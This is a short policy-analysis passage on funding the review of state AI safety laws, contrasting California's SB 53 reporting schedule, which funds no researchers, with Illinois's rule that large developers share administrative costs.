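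The most serious practical risk is that nobody pays for the review. Casper and colleagues note that governments tend to invest too little in gathering evidence when they design institutions. California has already published a schedule of SB 53's yearly reports up to 2039, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but the schedule does not fund researchers. Illinois does better by requiring large developers to share the cost of administering its law, including any shortfall from earlier years. If that cost were $6 million a year and ten companies qualified, each would pay $600,000, less than the maximum fine for a first violation. The statute does not mention re-tests or an independent evaluator, so legislators would have to add them before the fees could cover them.
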